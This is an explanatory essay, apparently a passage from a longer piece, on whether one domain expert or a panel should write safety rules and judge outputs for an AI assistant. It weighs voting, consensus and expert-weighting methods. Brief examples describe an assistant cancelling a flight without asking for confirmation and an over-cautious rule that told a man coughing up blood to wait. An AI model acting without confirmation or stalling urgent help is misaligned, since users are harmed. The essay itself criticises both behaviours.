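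The main attraction of relying on one expert is speed. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* suggests that the expert spend 30 minutes reading 20–50 outputs after each significant change to the product. Three experts doing the same reading would spend a combined 90 minutes, plus time to discuss any disagreements.

Rules written by one person also tend to be more consistent. A pharmacist who wrote the rule against stopping apixaban would probably notice if her next rule, about missed doses, contradicted it, while two colleagues who wrote the rules without consulting each other might not.

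Relying on one expert also makes responsibility clearer, because the company knows whom to ask about a rule if it hurts someone. Husain argues in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (hamel.dev) that experts who shape a product come to feel invested in it. *How to Leverage Domain Expertise* (Lovejoy, 2026) also recommends a principal expert who has clear accountability and takes part in product decisions.

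Husain and Shankar say that large organisations, and those that work across several fields or cultures, may need several experts and should measure how much those experts agree. They also say that whoever fills the role must have real expertise. Husain calls it "a recipe for disaster" when developers judge the outputs themselves or ask their boss to do it, and he tells founders who take the role to check their assumptions against feedback from users.

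The advice is based on experience, including Husain's work with more than 30 companies, and he and Shankar describe it as opinion that won't apply everywhere. It also concerns quality in general, where a wrong judgment may only leave a clumsy reply uncorrected, while a mistake about a safety rule can lead to someone being injured.

### One person's approach becomes the policy

Suppose a company had hired only one of the three psychiatrists whose clinical philosophies differed. Depending on which one it hired, its assistant might keep reminding distressed users that it was an AI, or rarely mention it. Either way, the engineers would have no reason to suspect that another psychiatrist would have chosen differently.

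Automation can spread one expert's standards much further. When Husain helped the software company Honeycomb build an assistant that writes data queries, the team put critiques from its expert, Phillip, into the instructions for a language model that judged the queries. The model could then apply Phillip's standards to far more queries than he had time to read, but it would also repeat any mistakes in his critiques. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* warns that a judge built on one expert's labels inherits that person's biases.

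### Gaps in experience become gaps in the rules

A pharmacist who has worked only on adult surgical wards may know a lot about managing apixaban before an operation but have little experience of advising breastfeeding mothers, so she is unlikely to think of a rule for them. If she also reviews the assistant's conversations, she may not notice when it gives a breastfeeding mother a bad answer. PEIRS was open to the same problem because one pathologist maintained all its rules.

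This kind of gap is hard to find from inside the company. Users complain about false blocks, and the log records which rule caused them, but a missing rule produces no log entry. The company could look for gaps by asking a colleague from a different setting, such as a maternity unit, to review a sample of conversations that the pharmacist has accepted.

### "Anxiety rules"

A single bad experience can also lead an expert to write too much. Suppose the pharmacist once treated a patient on apixaban who bled around the spine after a spinal injection. She might have the assistant ask every user on a blood thinner about injections, back pain and numbness, even those who only want to know about hay fever tablets. A colleague who had never seen such a case would be more likely to ask whether those questions were worth asking.

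Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, call these "anxiety rules". They claim that experts overestimate how often rare events happen, so they write complicated rules for unusual cases and miss broader patterns. This is plausible, because people generally recall vivid events more easily, but Krukrubo and colleagues only assert it. They did not watch any experts write rules or measure how complicated those rules became.

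They tested a way to predict which customers would leave a company. They combined patterns that software had found in the data with rules written by hand.

| Rules used | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Software's patterns only | 75.15% |
| Software's patterns and three manual rules | 90.05% |
| Eight manual rules only | 92.90% |
| Software's patterns and four manual rules | 94.00% |

The jump from 75% to 90% suggests that a few well-chosen manual rules can add a lot. The comparison between four rules and eight is much weaker evidence that the other four were unnecessary. The version with four rules also had the software's patterns, so the number of manual rules wasn't the only difference. The 1.1-point gap is about 22 customers in a test set of 2,000 and could be due to chance. Combined accuracy also counts whether the model gives the right explanation for its prediction, and the two versions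 used different sets of explanations.

The method for choosing the four rules would be risky in medicine. Krukrubo and colleagues considered replacing a manual rule if it covered less than 1% of the customers who left. The pharmacist's rule for users who are coughing up blood might apply to fewer than 1% of conversations, yet it could be her most important rule. The paper suggests that experts might have to write nearly all the rules when the event of interest is rare. The event was common in the paper's own data, where about 56% of customers left.

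A second expert can help distinguish anxiety from foresight by asking how often the feared case occurs and how bad it would be. The spinal bleeding is rare but can cause paralysis, so a narrow rule for users who mention a recent spinal injection would make sense.

### Errors that look like judgements

When one person sets the standard, their verdicts are correct by definition. In an example from Husain's guide, an assistant cancels a user's flight without asking for confirmation. The reviewer in the sample critique calls this a "critical oversight" but passes the answer because the user did ask to cancel. Another reviewer could reasonably fail it because, without confirmation, an assistant that misunderstood which flight the user meant would cancel the wrong one. With a single reviewer, nobody can tell whether the pass was deliberate or a mistake.

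Chrome for Developers suggests a check for teams with only one expert. A week after labelling the data, the expert relabels a random 10% of it without seeing her earlier verdicts. If many verdicts change, her criteria are unclear or she is applying them inconsistently. But an expert who learned outdated advice about apixaban will give the same wrong verdict both times, and the check will make her look reliable. Finding that error requires an outside source, such as current guidance or a colleague.

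### Absence, departure and misuse

A lone expert can also become unavailable. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent 12 weeks following a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. Its teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to design criteria for judging the chatbot. Some worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it became training data. When the team couldn't get enough material from them, it added artificially generated material. This team had several experts, so these problems would probably be worse for a company with only one.

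If the expert leaves, her rules remain, but much of the reasoning behind them is lost because colleagues can no longer ask her about it. Suppose the pharmacist's successor finds a rule that refers users to their prescriber if they take apixaban and a certain antifungal drug. A note such as "raises bleeding risk" would explain why the rule exists, but not whether the pharmacist considered and rejected other antifungals or forgot them.

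The last risk arises if one account can both write and activate rules. Someone who stole the pharmacist's password could then change the advice that every user receives, and she could do the same by accident if she typed "advise" instead of "do not advise". At the 5,000 answers a year assumed earlier, the faulty rule would affect nearly 100 answers in its first week. Requiring approval from other people, as Agent Gym does for changes to its rules book, protects against both stolen passwords and mistakes, provided that the approvers read what they approve.

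### How much a majority vote helps

Suppose that each expert gives the wrong verdict in 20% of cases and that their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

Two extra experts therefore cut the error rate almost in half. But experts' errors are rarely independent, because some cases mislead everybody. Suppose half of each expert's errors come from such cases. Then 10% of cases mislead all three experts, and voting can't correct those errors. In the remaining 90%, each expert errs 11.1% of the time, which keeps each expert's overall error rate at 20%, and a majority is wrong 3.4% of the time. The majority's overall error rate is 10% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 13%.

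| Experts voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if half of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

When experts share errors, using three experts instead of one removes about a third of the mistakes. Going from three to nine triples the cost but removes only three percentage points more.

Voting can even make errors more common. If each expert gets a certain kind of case wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time. The 20% and the half are assumptions, and a company would need cases with known answers to estimate its own figures.

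### Why similar experts add little

Three pharmacists who trained at the same school and work in the same hospital have read the same textbooks and seen similar patients. If guidance on apixaban changes and their hospital is slow to adopt the change, all three will be out of date. They might agree on nearly every case, and the company could mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right.

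An expert with different training is more likely to catch such errors, but a simple majority vote can override her. Suppose the company replaces one of the three pharmacists with a dentist who knows the new guidance. When a case misleads both remaining pharmacists, they still outvote her, so she helps only if her objection makes them look at the evidence again. The company should therefore treat a lone dissent about safety, especially from someone in a different profession, as a reason to stop and check.

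### Writing separate drafts before a discussion

If three experts meet to write a rule, whoever speaks first may set the direction for the others. If each writes a draft alone, their errors are more independent, and the drafts include points that only one of them thought of. One pharmacist may start with heart valves and another with kidney disease, and the final rule might need to cover both.

This costs more, though not much more per failure if the rule prevents many of them. In the earlier example, the blood-thinner rule took 45 minutes to write, at $2 a minute. Two more drafts would cost $180, and a half-hour discussion between three people another $180. That would double the one-off cost from $360 to $720, but raise the cost per failure prevented only from $2.50 to $3.40. For a rule that prevents one failure a year, the extra drafts would be much harder to justify on cost alone.

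### Keep-or-delete votes

Experts can instead vote on criteria that a model has already drafted. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) used votes to build a test of how well AI models question patients. It has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria, most of them about what a competent doctor should ask.

Language models drafted the criteria using medical guidelines, and other models scored and improved the drafts. Three experts then voted independently to keep or delete each criterion and could suggest changes. A criterion needed two votes to be kept. Finally, the team merged overlapping criteria and reworded the rest to reflect the experts' suggestions.

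Each vote is quick, but three votes on each of 60,000 criteria make 180,000 votes. At ten seconds each, they would take 500 hours and cost $60,000 at $2 a minute, not counting votes on the criteria that the experts rejected. In describing the vote, Gong and colleagues don't report the hours it took or how often the experts agreed, and they don't mention a second vote on the reworded criteria. An edit could therefore have changed the meaning of something the experts had approved.

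A majority rule is good at removing one expert's odd ideas, including anxiety rules, but it is less suited to rare dangers. Suppose that each of three experts independently has a 60% chance of recognising that a question is essential. At least one will recognise it 94% of the time, but two or more will do so only 65% of the time. If each expert votes to delete whatever she doesn't recognise as essential, the majority will delete the question in more than a third of cases. A better rule for safety criteria would be that when one expert says a criterion prevents serious harm, the others can't delete it until they have read her reason.

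The company should also keep the individual votes. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a single majority label hides how divided the raters were. The company should review a criterion that passed by two votes to one before one that all three experts wanted.

### Independent review, then consensus

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts discuss their disagreements instead of counting votes. Workerville tests how AI agents behave when supervisors, other agents or their own stored memories encourage unsafe actions. It has 210 tasks, each reviewed by someone other than its author. If reviewers found a problem, the draft was revised and reviewed again.

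Language models then judged whether the agents had acted safely. One group of three experts labelled 956 records of agents' behaviour, which the judges used as examples, and a second group of three labelled another 600 to test the judges. In both groups, each expert first gave a verdict alone and noted the evidence for it. The group then discussed disagreements and settled on one label.

Keeping the groups separate was a good precaution, because the experts who wrote the examples would otherwise have tested the judges against their own opinions. The judges matched the second group's labels 95–98% of the time, so the two groups seem to have applied similar standards.

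However, all six experts belonged to the research team and used the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would agree. Each had at least two years of research experience in agent safety, which is relevant to spotting a leaked password. But 23 of the tasks involve health and 30 involve finance, and Luo and colleagues don't mention any clinicians or accountants among the six.

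The process was also expensive, because three labels for each of the 1,556 records meant more than 4,600 labels, plus time for discussion. It can also be unclear from a consensus who gave way. If the most senior person tends to win the arguments, the labels mostly reflect one expert's opinion, even though the company paid for three. Recording each expert's verdict before the discussion would show whether this was happening.

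### Weighting experts by their record

Experts usually count equally in votes and discussions, but some are better than others. If one expert is right 95% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right only 89% of the time. The company would then do better to listen to the best expert alone, but it is hard to know who that is.

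In the 1980s and 1990s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed the classical model, a method for testing experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as how many patients in 1,000 will have a stroke after pausing a drug. The experts first answer questions, often about ten, whose answers the organisers already know. For each question they give three numbers: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

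The method scores two things. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's probabilities imply. With 20 questions, about 18 should lie between the low and high values, split evenly around the middle one. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges that are too wide to be useful. The weight is then:

weight = calibration × information, or 0 if calibration is below a cut-off

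An expert who is confident but often wrong therefore gets little or no say, however senior she is.

The evidence for the method is mixed. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications and found that weighted combinations beat equal weights in all but one. But they scored the weights on the same questions used to set them, a practice the decision analyst Robert Clemen had criticized in 2008. When Colson and Cooke set some questions aside for testing, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated than equal weights, though about twice as informative.

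The method would need some adaptation for safety rules, because reviewers mostly give yes-or-no verdicts. The company could test its experts on old conversations whose outcomes it knows. Twenty conversations would be too few to rank the experts reliably, since an expert who is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least 18 right.

The test questions also need factual answers. A test can show which pharmacist knows more about drug interactions. But if the correct answer to a question about good care is just another psychiatrist's opinion, the test will give the most weight to whoever shares that opinion, and the company will again be relying on a single school of thought.

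### When one expert and a second reviewer are enough

A second reviewer provides much of the protection of a panel at a lower cost. Suppose again that each expert errs in 20% of cases, and that the company investigates every disagreement. If the experts' errors are independent, two experts are both wrong in only 4% of cases, while a majority of three is wrong in 10.4%. If half of their errors are shared, these figures rise to 11% and 13%. The figures for two experts assume that every investigation finds the right answer, which is optimistic. The two would also disagree in 18–32% of cases, and each disagreement takes time to settle.

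The benefit of a second reviewer depends on her forming her own opinion, so she should read the failed conversation and write down her verdict before she sees the proposed rule. Ideally, she has different training from the first expert. As Chrome for Developers notes, two people can't break a tie, so the company also needs to decide in advance who will settle disagreements.

For routine verdicts, the reviewer can check a sample. If the two experts would disagree in 15% of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 96% chance of containing at least one disagreement. If they would disagree in 5%, the chance is 64%. New safety rules are few enough that she can review all of them.

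Relying on one expert suits a narrow product when its users have similar needs, its field has clear published standards, and a mistake is unlikely to cause permanent harm before someone corrects it. The apixaban rule mostly meets these conditions, since there is guidance to check it against and it mainly sends users to their prescriber. Rules for answering suicidal users need several experts with different approaches, because clinicians disagree about good care and the harm from a mistake can be irreversible.

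In an emergency, one expert should be able to add a narrow rule at once, with a second review the next working day. That review matters even when the rule only makes the assistant more cautious. The pharmacist's first rule was cautious, and it led the assistant to tell a man who was coughing up blood to wait for his prescriber. Removing or loosening a safety rule is seldom as urgent, so it can wait for a second reviewer's approval.
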